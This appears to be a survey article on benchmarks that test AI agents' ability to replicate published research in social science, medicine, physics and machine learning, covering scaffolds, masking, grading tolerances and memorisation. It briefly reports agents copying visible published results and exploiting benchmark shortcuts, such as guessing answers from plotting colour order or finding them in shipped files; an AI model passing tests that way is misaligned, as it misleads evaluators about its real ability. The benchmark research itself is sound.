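# Replication benchmarks outside machine learning, and what they show about AI agents' ability to do machine learning research

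## What replication tasks ask of an AI agent, and why other fields are compared with machine learning

Replication, broadly, means obtaining a published scientific result a second time to check it. This is slow work for people. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *REPRO-Bench* that one effort to reproduce 110 papers in economics and political science involved 347 social scientists, and that an earlier psychology project took more than five years to cover 100 studies. Since 2024, researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with known answers) that measure how much of this work an AI system can do alone.

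The benchmarks test agents, which are language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, that work through many steps by running code, reading files and using tools. A language model by itself only produces text, so software around it, called a scaffold, runs the commands it writes and returns the output or error message. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of time. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are scaffolds for general programming work. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler scaffold, with tools for running Python and shell commands, handling files and submitting the answer, and allowed six hours for each attempt. Any score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) ran one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, in three scaffolds, which helps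 to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

### One paper, four tasks

"Replication task" here covers several different jobs. A 2010 paper by Ghabach and colleagues on adenoid cystic carcinoma of the breast, an uncommon cancer, illustrates the differences. It used data from SEER, a US cancer registry, and one of its findings was that the women's mean age at diagnosis was 63. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) includes the 2010 paper in SEER-Repro, a benchmark of 20 studies that used the registry.

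Rerunning means obtaining the results with the authors' own code and data. If Ghabach and colleagues had published their analysis scripts, the agent would receive these with the registry records, install the necessary software, find the right command, run it and report the mean age. It would need to know almost nothing about cancer. The scripts usually cause the problems. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) lists missing packages, incompatible software versions and file paths that exist only on the author's machine. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for rerunning.

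In a reimplementation task, the agent receives the paper, or a description of its methods, without the original scripts and must write new code. Liu and colleagues set this task. Before calculating an average, the agent has to work out which registry records count as this cancer, which years the paper covers and which patients it excludes. A wrong choice yields a number that looks as plausible as the right one. In sciences that rely on simulation, the agent often has to generate the data as well. *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) provides a paper from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and public simulation software. The agent must simulate particle collisions, apply the paper's selection rules and submit the number of events it expects in each category. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) supplies only instructions and the paper for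 each of 30 physics tasks.

Replication with new data tests whether a finding holds beyond the original sample. For the breast cancer paper, the new data could come from another country's registry. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) sets such tasks for 39 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. The agent starts with the paper and one claim in it. It extracts the details of the original study, searches the web for suitable data where such data exist, writes an analysis plan, runs the analysis, and decides whether the claim passed. By a criterion fixed beforehand, a claim passes if the new data show a statistically significant effect in the same pattern as the original. The benchmark supplies the new data for the later stages, so an agent whose search fails can still attempt them. Human researchers had already tested all 39 claims, and 19 did not pass, so an agent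 that always answered "passed" would be wrong about half the time.

In reproducibility assessment, the agent judges how reproducible a paper is. REPRO-Bench, by Hu and colleagues, gives the agent the paper, its code and data, and a list of its major findings. The agent returns a score from 1 (major findings irreproducible) to 4 (fully reproducible). A score of 2 means the code has minor errors, and a 3 means there are small errors in reporting, such as rounding 3.848 to 3.85 and then to 3.9 instead of 3.8. The correct scores come from reports by human experts. An agent that had obtained the mean age of 63 from the paper's scripts would still have to look for mistakes in how that number was produced.

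Some benchmarks fall into more than one of these categories. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides code or data for some claims and only the paper for others. In a few cases it provides finished simulation output that the agent only has to interpret.

The names of the benchmarks are a poor guide to what an agent has to do, so it is safer to look at what the agent receives. The US National Academies, whose definitions Hu and colleagues follow in REPRO-Bench, reserve "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and methods, and "replicability" for results from new data. But Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, use "replicating" to mean reimplementing machine learning (ML) papers, and Ye and colleagues use it the same way for astrophysics. Qiu and colleagues call reimplementation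 "reproduction", a word that Siegel and colleagues use for rerunning. ReplicationBench and ReplicatorBench have similar names, but only ReplicatorBench involves new data.

### Masking, tolerance and scoring

A published paper contains its own answers, so an agent could copy the mean age of 63 from the text. Masking removes the reported results before the agent reads the paper. Ye and colleagues remove the figures and any values that would reveal an answer. Kohler and colleagues withhold the whole paper. A separate language model writes a description of the methods without the numerical results, and the agent fills in blank copies of the paper's tables. In preliminary versions, agents could see the results and often copied them. In computational biology, *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives agents a guide to the methods that leaves out the findings.

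*PaperBenchX* (2026), a benchmark from UniPat AI, leaves the reported values visible, but its evaluation software deletes the agent's output, reruns the agent's code on a clean system, and scores only the new output. None of these measures fully protects against memorisation, in which a model gives a correct answer because the paper or its results were in its training data.

Tolerance is how far an agent's number may lie from the reference value and still count as correct. Some allowance is necessary, because random sampling, software versions and revised data all shift results slightly. Liu and colleagues count a number as reproduced if

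|agent's value − published value| / |published value| ≤ 0.05,

and as close if the error is above 5% but no more than 10%. For a mean age of 63, anything from 59.85 to 66.15 years passes. That is a generous band for an average age, and an agent that had selected somewhat wrong patients might well land inside it, although Liu and colleagues also check the method. Other builders set the width differently. Ye and colleagues ask the papers' authors for a separate tolerance for each result, while Siegel and colleagues run the code three times by hand and accept answers within the range that those runs would lead one to expect.

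When the answer is more than a number, graders often use a rubric (a weighted list of requirements) and a second language model as judge. In *SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the judge compares an agent's code with the ML paper's specifications without running the code.

An agent's score also depends on whether results are counted by task or by paper. A task-level score is the share of individual questions that an agent answers correctly, while a paper-level score is the share of papers for which it answers every question correctly. Suppose a paper has four questions and the agent has a 90% chance on each, independently. The expected task-level score is 90%, but the chance of getting the whole paper right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Rubric-based benchmarks similarly have a partial score, which is the average credit for the steps completed, and a full rate, which is the share of tasks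 completed almost entirely. *PaperBenchX* counts a task towards the full rate if the agent earns more than 90% of the available credit.

### Why machine learning papers count as a sign of research ability

Starace and colleagues argue that the ability of AI agents to replicate ML research on their own is worth tracking because it could accelerate progress in ML. They offer PaperBench as a possible measure for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which describe how the companies monitor dangerous capabilities.

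Replication tasks can provide evidence about research ability because the two kinds of work overlap. A researcher with a new idea has to implement it, run experiments, find out why they fail, and often rebuild earlier methods for comparison. An agent that cannot do this for a finished paper, where somebody has already shown that the experiment works, is unlikely to do it for an untried idea. Siegel and colleagues call reproduction a necessary step towards agents that do novel research. Ye and colleagues go further and say they believe that faithful replication probably predicts reliability in real research.

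Failure at replication supports a safer conclusion about an agent's research ability than success does. A replication task supplies the question and usually the method, so success cannot show that an agent would choose a question worth asking, as Koch and colleagues concede about their own benchmark. *NatureBench* (2026) raises a related objection to paper-based tests and hides the method. It gives the agent data and a goal from a paper in a Nature-family journal, and the agent has to devise a method that competes with the published one.

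Most ML papers use much the same combination of Python, standard libraries and well-documented methods, and language models have probably seen a great deal of all three. Because the three rarely appear separately in ML papers, an agent's replication score on those papers cannot show which of them its success depended on. This hardly matters for routine ML work, since an agent that is good at ML through long exposure to ML code is still good at it. It matters when research moves away from familiar methods, or when an ML score is used as evidence about an agent's ability in chemistry. Papers from other fields change parts of the combination. An epidemiology study uses statistics but no neural networks, and an antenna study may need Ansys HFSS, a commercial simulator of electromagnetic fields.

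### Four explanations for a difference between fields

If agents do better or worse on ML papers than on others, one possible explanation is general research skill, meaning the ability to recover a procedure from an incomplete description, plan a long piece of work, diagnose failures and check the outcome. If this skill mainly determines performance, agents should rank in much the same order in every field, an improved model should do better in all of them, and scores should differ little between fields once tasks are equally long and equally well specified. A stable ranking alone is weak evidence, because newer models tend to have better general skill, more exposure to code and more scientific knowledge all at once, and any of these could keep the order stable.

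Familiarity is the advantage an agent gets from having seen much similar code, tools or methods in training. If familiarity drives scores, they should depend more on the tools than on the subject. A biology paper with a standard Python analysis should be about as easy as an ML paper, and within a single field, agents should do better on Python projects than on those in less common languages. Simulators and analysis programs made for one field should cause trouble even where the science is simple. *PaperBenchX* makes this somewhat more plausible by contrasting the relatively uniform software of ML with the varied simulators of other disciplines. Huang and colleagues treat it as an open question whether success in ordinary software engineering transfers to scientific work at all.

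Agents may fail because they lack knowledge of a field's science, which is different from not knowing its software. Papers leave out what specialists take for granted, and Faroughy and colleagues stress that agents must fill such gaps in collider papers with physical reasoning and domain knowledge. If this explanation is right, agents should fail mostly at unstated choices, such as the boundary conditions of a simulation or the definition of a patient group. Their code would run and return plausible numbers for the wrong physical system or the wrong patients. Adding the missing convention to the instructions should then raise scores sharply, but it should help much less if the obstacle is an unfamiliar program.

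These two explanations are hard to separate in practice because papers that use an unfamiliar simulator also tend to involve unfamiliar physics. Either could explain a low score on an antenna task. Evidence that varies one while holding the other fixed, such as a comparison of programming languages within one discipline, is more useful than another average for a whole field.

The difference may also come from how researchers built the tests. Alizadeh and colleagues kept only reproduction tasks that gave identical results in three manual runs, and added a few that are impossible for lack of data, so a wrong answer points to the agent rather than to faulty materials. Liu and colleagues had less control, because SEER's current releases leave out Detroit and nobody can rebuild some of the older patient groups from them exactly. If test construction explains the gap, scores in any field should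 be higher when a test supplies code and allows loose tolerances, and lower when it grades whole papers strictly. Scores on two differently built benchmarks in one discipline should also differ about as much as scores from two disciplines. The date of a test matters as well, since Starace and colleagues evaluated models from early 2025 and *PaperBenchX* covers models from late 2026.

The table lists the design of each benchmark. Most of the benchmarks that supply code are in social science, while the physics benchmarks withhold it, so a simple comparison of the two fields would not separate the effect of subject from the effect of design. *PaperBenchX* is the closest counterpart to PaperBench outside ML. Both bar the use of the authors' code, rerun each submission from scratch and grade it with a rubric, but each PaperBenchX task covers one key experiment rather than a whole paper.

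| Benchmark | Field | Size | Authors' code supplied? | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, Starace and colleagues | ML | 20 papers | No | Fresh rerun; rubric with LLM judge |
| SA-Bench, Hu and colleagues | ML | 30 papers | No | LLM judge reads the code |
| CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues | Computer science, medicine, social science | 90 papers, 270 tasks | Yes | Comparison with three manual runs |
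| SocSci-Repro-Bench, Alizadeh and colleagues | Social science | 54 papers, 221 tasks | Yes | Comparison with manual results |
| REPRO-Bench, Hu and colleagues | Social science | 112 papers | Yes | Comparison with experts' scores |
| Unnamed, Kohler and colleagues | Social science | 48 papers | No | Cell-by-cell comparison of tables |
| ReplicatorBench, Nguyen and colleagues | Social and behavioural science | 39 papers | In one of two settings | Programmed checks and LLM judge |
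| SEER-Repro, Liu and colleagues | Cancer epidemiology | 20 papers, 2,190 claims | No | Verification agent; 5% tolerance |
| BixBench3, Koch and colleagues | Computational biology | 20 tasks | No | Programmed comparison with published outputs |
| ReplicationBench, Ye and colleagues | Astrophysics | 20 papers, 111 tasks | No | Numbers within authors' tolerances |
| Collider-Bench, Faroughy and colleagues | Particle physics | 4 papers, 10 tasks | No | Distance between histograms |
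| PRBench, Qiu and colleagues | Physics, 11 subfields | 30 tasks | No | Rubric with grading agent |
| AutoMat, Huang and colleagues | Materials science | 10 papers, 85 claims | For some claims | LLM evaluator, five-point scale |
| *PaperBenchX* | Engineering, chemistry, materials, biology, robotics | 93 papers, 93 tasks | No | Fresh rerun; rubric with programmed checks and LLM judge |

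## Rerunning published code in computer science, medicine and social science

An agent has less to work out when rerunning published code than in the other replication tasks, because the code is already written. Siegel and colleagues at Princeton University released CORE-Bench in September 2024 to measure how well agents do this. They chose papers from three disciplines and in two programming languages to compare accuracy across them. SUPER, another benchmark of that time, did not allow this comparison because it consisted of AI papers with Python code, according to *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, a post by CORE-Bench's authors on the blog AI Snake Oil.

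### How CORE-Bench works

The papers come from Code Ocean, a website where researchers publish code and data together with the software environment the code needs. Siegel and colleagues started with 5,090 of these packages and kept 90, with 37 from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. The computer science group is broader than ML and includes an analysis of indoor air quality. All 90 packages use Python or R.

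Each package had to contain a README file (the instructions that usually accompany code), finish running in under 45 minutes on Code Ocean's hardware, take up less than 10 GB, and start with a fairly simple command. Its results had to be similar from run to run. The researchers rejected one package that gave a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. They also checked that every package they kept worked on their own machines.

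This last check excludes papers whose code fails, and such papers are common. In earlier studies that Siegel and colleagues collected, people could not fully reproduce 10 of 28 ML papers, 21 of 71 in political science and 128 of 203 in economics, even with code and data available. Alizadeh and colleagues criticise CORE-Bench for the resulting bias towards reproducible projects. Siegel and colleagues chose to screen papers because testing one unscreened paper can take hours and they wanted to know whether an agent can run code that does work. Their benchmark can therefore show whether agents handle working code better in one field than in another, but not which field's code works more often.

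For each paper the researchers wrote between one and eight questions about the output, 181 in total. An agent might have to report a neural network's test accuracy after a certain stage of training, or read a correlation off a plot. Every paper appears at three levels of help, which makes 270 tasks:

| Level | What the agent receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The complete output of a successful run | Find the answers |
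| Medium | Code, data and a Dockerfile, a recipe from which the program Docker builds a working software environment | Run one Docker command, then find the answers |
| Hard | Code, data and README, but no Dockerfile | Install the software, work out the command, run it, then find the answers |

CORE-Bench scores agents by paper, counting a task as correct only if the agent answers every question about the paper correctly. Each task includes at least one question that an agent cannot answer by guessing, such as one with an open-ended numerical answer.

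### A task at the hardest level

One package contains a script that simulates how something spreads through a network. CORE-Agent, which Siegel and colleagues built and ran with OpenAI's model GPT-4o, read the README and the script. It found no list of required libraries, so it installed a general library for working with networks and ran the script. The script failed because another library, network_diffusion, was missing. The agent found this library online and installed version 0.14.4, but the script failed again because it needed a component that existed only in version 0.6. The agent realised that it needed an older version but reached its cost limit before it could find out which one. Siegel and colleagues remark that a person could find this difficult too. The agent's problems were all with installing software, and none required knowledge of epidemics.

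If the installation had worked, the agent would still have had to find the right table or figure in the output files and write its answers to a report file under the exact labels given in the task. When a package wrote its output to several files, agents often took the answer from the wrong figure.

The range of accepted answers around the three manual runs is a 95% prediction interval, which should contain the next run's result 95% of the time. For three runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the interval is

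*m* ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3),

or about five standard deviations on either side of the mean. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary from run to run. For the rest *s* is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single number.

### Results in 2024, by discipline and language

CORE-Agent is a version of AutoGPT, an open-source general-purpose agent, with added hints and an automatic check of the report file. Siegel and colleagues used half of the papers to develop it and the other 45 to test it. With GPT-4o, it solved 60% of the test tasks at the easy level, 58% at the medium level and 21% at the hard level. The original AutoGPT solved 36%, 38% and 7% with the same model.

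These figures are long out of date as measures of ability, but the drop between levels is still informative. The medium and hard levels have the same science, code and questions. The hard level only removes the Dockerfile, and the agent's score fell by 36 percentage points without it. For an agent in 2024, rerunning a paper was largely a test of installing software. Raising the spending limit from $4 to $10 a task did not help much, increasing the score on the development papers from 26% to 31%.

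Agents did best on computer science papers, and much better on Python tasks than on R tasks. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the difference between languages might explain the gap between disciplines, because computer science papers disproportionately use Python. They say R was harder because many R packages produce an entire manuscript as a PDF, which the agent then has to search, and because R libraries can take much longer to install. Neither reason concerns the content of medicine or social science, and slow installation would delay an R expert just as much.

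The kind of question may also have contributed to the differences between disciplines. At the easy level, where the agent only reads finished output, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o answered 88% of text questions correctly but 59% of questions about figures. Only figure questions were asked about 9 of the 37 computer science papers, compared with 19 of 28 in social science and 16 of 25 in medicine. If each paper had one question and the disciplines were otherwise equally hard, the mix of questions alone would put computer science about 12 points ahead of social science.

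The samples were also small. The test set has 18 papers in computer science, 14 in social science and 13 in medicine, so a single paper changes a discipline's score by six to eight points. The agent's 21% at the hard level represents 29 successes in 135 attempts over three runs. It was also inconsistent, solving 31% of the tasks at least once in three tries but only 9% every time. The result for computer science is therefore weak evidence that its papers were easier to rerun, and even weaker evidence that the subject itself was the reason.

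### How a different scaffold solved the benchmark

Progress over the following year looked slow. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project by the same group to compare models under common conditions, tested 19 models on the hard level. GPT-5 solved 27% of the tasks with the CORE-Agent scaffold. By November 2025, the best result with that scaffold was 51%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42%.

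Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead, and it scored 78% under the same automatic grading. Sayash Kapoor, a co-creator of CORE-Bench, reported this on 3 December 2025 in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Kapoor's team had checked Carlini's results by hand and found problems in nine tasks. In some, the single-number intervals had led the grader to reject answers for tiny rounding differences. In others, the question was vague and the grader had rejected valid readings of it. The team marked eight such answers as correct and dropped one task because its dataset was no longer online. That raised the score to 95%, with two tasks unsolved. These problems had gone unnoticed when the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks, because few agents got far enough to run into them.

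The table shows Kapoor's comparison of the two scaffolds before any manual correction. The figures for Opus 4.1 also appear on the project's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 solved 16 more of the 45 tasks after the change of scaffold, which is more than the total number of social science tasks in the test set. This comparison is cleaner than the one between disciplines because only the scaffold changed, while the disciplines differed in both language and question type. The scaffold can also change which model scores higher, since Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent but lost to it by a wide margin in Claude Code. Comparing two fields with a different scaffold for each could therefore produce a large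 gap unrelated to the fields.

Kapoor was unsure why the gap was so large. Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed hints, which had helped weaker models, might have got in the way of stronger ones. Later results complicate both explanations. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a corrected version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so the hints cannot hold back all strong models, while GPT-5.4 solved 51% there and 95% in Codex. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, a gap of 8 points compared with the original 36, so some of the original gap may have come from faulty tasks and strict grading. Scores also varied between versions of the same scaffold, with GPT-5.1 scoring about 40% higher in one release of Codex than in a later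 one.

Scaffolds also fail in different ways, which could create differences between fields. Nadgir and colleagues sorted 56 failures by cause and found that CORE-Agent most often reported the wrong quantity, while OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, mostly ran out of time or could not install a library. A scaffold that often cannot install libraries is likely to fail more R tasks, and therefore more of the social science papers.

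### The corrected benchmark and other fields

Nadgir and colleagues built the corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, after studying the agents' logs. Of the 45 hard tasks, 15 contained errors and 20 had shortcuts, including four with both problems. One question asked for the label of a blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which a common plotting library assigns colours. Other questions had their answers in files that came with the code. Some of the 95% score from December 2025 may therefore have come from tasks that did not require rerunning the code. The researchers removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10, which left 39.

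Scores were still near the maximum, and several agents missed only one task. Of the 39 tasks, 21 use R and 10 are in social science, so each of these agents solved at least 20 of the R tasks and at least 9 of the social science tasks. R was hardly a disadvantage any more for the best agents. With so few failures, a breakdown by discipline would mostly reflect which disciplines happened to contain the one or two difficult tasks. Weaker models could still show a pattern, and the UK AI Security Institute's implementation of Siegel and colleagues' benchmark lets users look for one by selecting tasks by field and language.

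Better handling of figures probably contributed. Claude Code and Codex rarely looked at plots. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code took its answer from an image in 3% of runs, compared with 62% for CORE-Agent, because it usually read the number from the code's text output or calculated it. An agent that works this way rarely needs to read a figure to answer the figure questions that may have held back agents in medicine and social science in 2024.

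Nadgir and colleagues also assembled CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution") to test whether the high scores extend to other subjects. It has ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, and two each from economics and computer science. They ran GPT-5.4 and four earlier OpenAI models in Codex, using twelve combinations of model and settings. Scores ranged from 84% to 100% and averaged about 91%, compared with 94% for the same combinations on v1.1. The difference is smaller than what a single task adds to the score.

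That is reassuring, though less conclusive than it looks. Nadgir and colleagues call the top five agents statistically indistinguishable if the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅ satisfy

*s*₁ − *s*₅ ≤ 1.96 × √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*],

where *n* is the number of tasks. The inner square root treats 19 tasks as if they were only about four independent ones, and the allowed gap comes to 29 points. A moderate difference between agents would pass unnoticed. The researchers also dropped five tasks after examining the failures of these same twelve agents. The tasks may well have been faulty, but a search that concentrates on failures tends to push scores up.

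The same paper includes a small comparison of ML with social science. Five of its authors tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex. Ten were award-winning papers from ML and related AI fields, and ten were social science papers that the Institute for Replication, a network that checks published studies, had already assessed. At least one attempt matched the published result for all ten social science papers and for eight of the ML papers. Of the other two ML papers, one gave a different number and the other gave no result.

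This reverses the order of 2024, but it is weak evidence of a difference between the fields. If two failures fell at random among 20 papers, both would land in the ML half about a quarter of the time. The selection also favoured social science, because the researchers knew that the Institute had been able to evaluate those papers, whereas nobody had checked the ML papers beforehand. Some of the successes may have come from people working without an agent. The study's main finding is that people working alone took about 2.1 times as long as people working with the agent. In 19 of its 25 sessions, the agent finished the work without help once a person had started it. Of the 122 obstacles it met, 74 came up during software setup.

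When an agent has working code, this kind of test no longer shows a difference between fields. An ML paper and a social science paper are now about equally manageable under these conditions, so any remaining gap has to come from harder work, such as repairing code that no longer runs or writing it from a description. This does not mean that all published work is easy to rerun. Kapoor points out that CORE-Bench covers only selected results from each paper and leaves out code that takes longer than 45 minutes.

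The logs from Nadgir and colleagues suggest how much harder it can be for agents to write code than to repair it. Agents succeeded 95% of the time when they found the cause of an error and fixed it in the original code, compared with 68% when they abandoned that code and wrote their own. The gap was about the same, 96% to 68%, on the 26 papers where agents had tried both, which suggests that it didn't arise just because agents rewrote the code for more difficult papers.

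## Reproducing social science findings from the authors' data and code

Social scientists upload their code and data to general archives such as the Open Science Framework or Dataverse more often than to Code Ocean, and anyone who downloads them has to recreate the authors' software setup. Alizadeh and colleagues released SocSci-Repro-Bench in June 2026 to test agents on code and data shared this way, from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication.

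### How SocSci-Repro-Bench works

The researchers searched for papers on 13 topics, including misinformation, polarisation and hate speech, mainly in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They kept papers whose code was in R, Python or Stata (a commercial statistics program) and produced at least two of the main-text figures or tables. They then ran each remaining paper's code three times by hand and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. The answer to one candidate question, about vaccine misinformation on Facebook, came out as 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38 in the three runs, so they left the question out.

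The result was 221 tasks, two to seven per paper. In 89 of them the agent reports a number, such as a regression coefficient to three decimal places. In 87 it interprets a plot, for example by naming the measure with the highest coefficient. In 29 it answers a yes-or-no question, and in six it gives a simple detail like an axis label. The remaining ten are impossible because the package lacks the necessary data, so the correct answer is "No Data". For example, the package for a paper on cheating in online surveys includes the German sample but not the American one, so the agent should report a cheating rate of 0.236 for Germany and "No Data" for the United States.

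Research assistants removed titles, authors' names and saved results from the files. The agents could install software but could not search the web, and in the main test they did not see the paper. The instructions for each paper named the main scripts, but the agents had to work out from the files which scripts to run and in what order.

As with CORE-Bench, this screening means the scores do not measure how reproducible published work is. Alizadeh and colleagues expect agents to do worse on ordinary packages, which are often incomplete or poorly documented.

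### Claude Code and Codex on the same papers

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly on average over three runs, and answered every task correctly for 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1% of the tasks correctly, and every task correctly for 35.8% of the papers. Both agents recognised all ten impossible tasks. Claude Code finished every analysis, while Codex hit an error it could not resolve in 17.8% of the tasks and 27.0% of the papers.

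The two agents had somewhat different tasks, however. Codex scored only 47.2% with the prompt written for Claude Code, so the researchers gave it a longer one with advice on fixing software problems. The longer prompt also required Codex to write a new script for the whole analysis and translate any Stata code into R, whereas Claude Code was instructed to run the original code and change it only when strictly necessary. Codex's task was therefore closer to reimplementation, with the authors' code as a guide. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents succeeded much less often when they rewrote code than when they repaired it, so requiring a new script may have offset some of the benefit of the extra advice. Codex did well at rerunning papers on the corrected CORE-Bench, where it solved 95% of the tasks with a slightly newer model.

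The table shows the results by programming language. Seven papers that mix Python and R are missing from the paper columns.

| Language | Tasks | Claude Code, tasks correct | Codex, tasks failed to run | Papers | Claude Code, papers correct | Codex, papers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 49 | 100% | 25% | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| R | 136 | 91.9% | 9.6% | 36 | 75% | 41.7% |
| Stata | 36 | 94.4% | 38.9% | 7 | 71.4% | 28.6% |

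Familiarity with Python does not seem to have been decisive, since Claude Code did best on Python but Codex answered only 40.0% of the Python tasks correctly, compared with 69.1% of the R tasks. Claude Code also did slightly better on Stata than on R, although R is free and much more widely used. The 49 Python tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion. At least 21 of them must come from packages that also contain R, because only four papers use Python alone and no paper has more than seven tasks.

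A separate exercise suggests that Codex understood the Python projects well enough. Alizadeh and colleagues asked both agents to infer each study's research questions from its anonymised code and data. Codex recovered 85.3% of the questions for Python papers, slightly more than Claude Code did, but only 64.0% for Stata papers. Its trouble with Python seems to have been in running the code and extracting the right result.

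### What broke, and whether it was the main obstacle

Most of the problems that stopped Codex were mundane, and Claude Code worked around such problems every time. The test machine did not have Stata. Some scripts looked for data in folders such as C:/Users/ or D:/Dropbox/, which existed only on the authors' computers, and others needed R packages that were not installed. Software updates also broke some code. For example, one Python project called a function that newer releases of the data library pandas no longer include. Some R scripts worked only inside RStudio, an interactive editor.

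Alizadeh and colleagues infer that, for the agents and tasks they tested, the main barrier to automated reproduction may be the brittleness of the software environment rather than the analysis itself. Their failure rates support this, but wrong answers were a slightly bigger problem for Codex than failures to run. It missed 37.9% of the tasks, 17.8% because the code failed to run and about 20% because the code ran but the answer was wrong. All of Claude Code's errors were wrong answers from code that ran. A working environment would not have prevented these mistakes, but they don't show that the statistics were hard, because some may have come from misreading a plot or mistranslating a script.

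*Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier, 2026) separates the two kinds of difficulty better, using a controlled experiment. The researchers took five R-based studies that reproduced fully and inserted faults to create 130 broken versions. The simplest versions had wrong file paths, missing packages or typing errors. Intermediate ones added problems such as outdated packages or missing variables. The hardest lacked whole functions or parts of the analysis, and often had simpler faults too. A repair counted only if the output matched the original. The researchers ran the open model Qwen3-Coder in two scaffolds and also without one, in a loop that allowed up to five attempts. The loop sent the model the script, the error log, the supporting code and the paper's text.

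| Qwen3-Coder in | Simple faults | Intermediate faults | Missing analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 96.3% | 91.7% | 82.1% |
| OpenCode | 81.5% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| No scaffold | 52.9% | 55.3% | 54.2% |

With either scaffold, missing analysis was harder to repair than a broken environment. Being able to look through the files and rerun the code helped most with simple faults, where Claude Code added 43 percentage points, compared with 28 for missing analysis. Environment faults are therefore easier for a capable agent to repair, and they are also the most common in practice. Shah and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 74% of shared R scripts failed in a clean environment.

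Human teams have had a different problem, working out how the raw data were processed. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project in which 67 teams checked 64 articles from one psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the authors' final dataset. When they started from the raw data, the figure fell to 28.4%, because they first had to reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data, excluded participants and built their variables. Alizadeh and colleagues had already screened out results that would not reproduce from the shared materials, so the brittle environment is the main barrier that remains once somebody has confirmed that the data and code reproduce the results.

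Few of the faults that stopped Codex are specific to social science. A hard-coded file path or an outdated pandas call would also stop an ML project, and an agent can fix either without knowing anything about political persuasion or prejudice. A high score on SocSci-Repro-Bench is therefore good evidence that an agent can get other people's software to run, but little evidence that it knows social science.

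### Could the agents have remembered the answers?

Most of the 54 papers appeared before the models finished training, so Alizadeh and colleagues checked for memorisation in two ways.

The researchers compared results on papers published before and after each model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. A model that relied on memory should do worse on the later papers. Claude Code answered 93.3% of the earlier tasks correctly and 96.2% of the later ones, while Codex answered 62.9% of the earlier tasks correctly and 62.5% of the later ones. Grouping the papers by when their preprints appeared gave a similar result.

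But the cutoffs were probably too early. The researchers used April 2025 for Claude Code and May 2024 for Codex, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* page gives 31 August 2025. According to the benchmark's list, 23 papers appeared after May 2024, but only six after August 2025. Most of the papers treated as unseen by Codex therefore fall within the period its training data covered, so the comparison for Codex reveals little. The split for Claude Code is less affected, since six of its eight later papers also appeared after August 2025, but eight papers are a small sample.

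The other check asked the agents to name each paper's title, authors, journal and year from the anonymised files. Claude Code gave the exact title for 18.5% of the papers, the authors for 20.4%, the journal for 27.8% and the year for 48.1%. It got all four right for six papers (11.1%). Codex mostly answered that it did not know, and it never identified a paper fully. It still solved 62.1% of the tasks, so an agent can do much of this work without recognising the study.

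This is better evidence against wholesale recall than comparing dates, but it does not rule out recall of individual papers. Claude Code evidently recognised some papers, since it is hard to guess ten exact titles from code and data alone. A model could also have seen a script in training without linking it to a title. Comparing accuracy on the recognised papers with accuracy on the others would be a more direct test. Neither check tests for broader familiarity, since an agent can have seen thousands of similar regression scripts without having seen this one.

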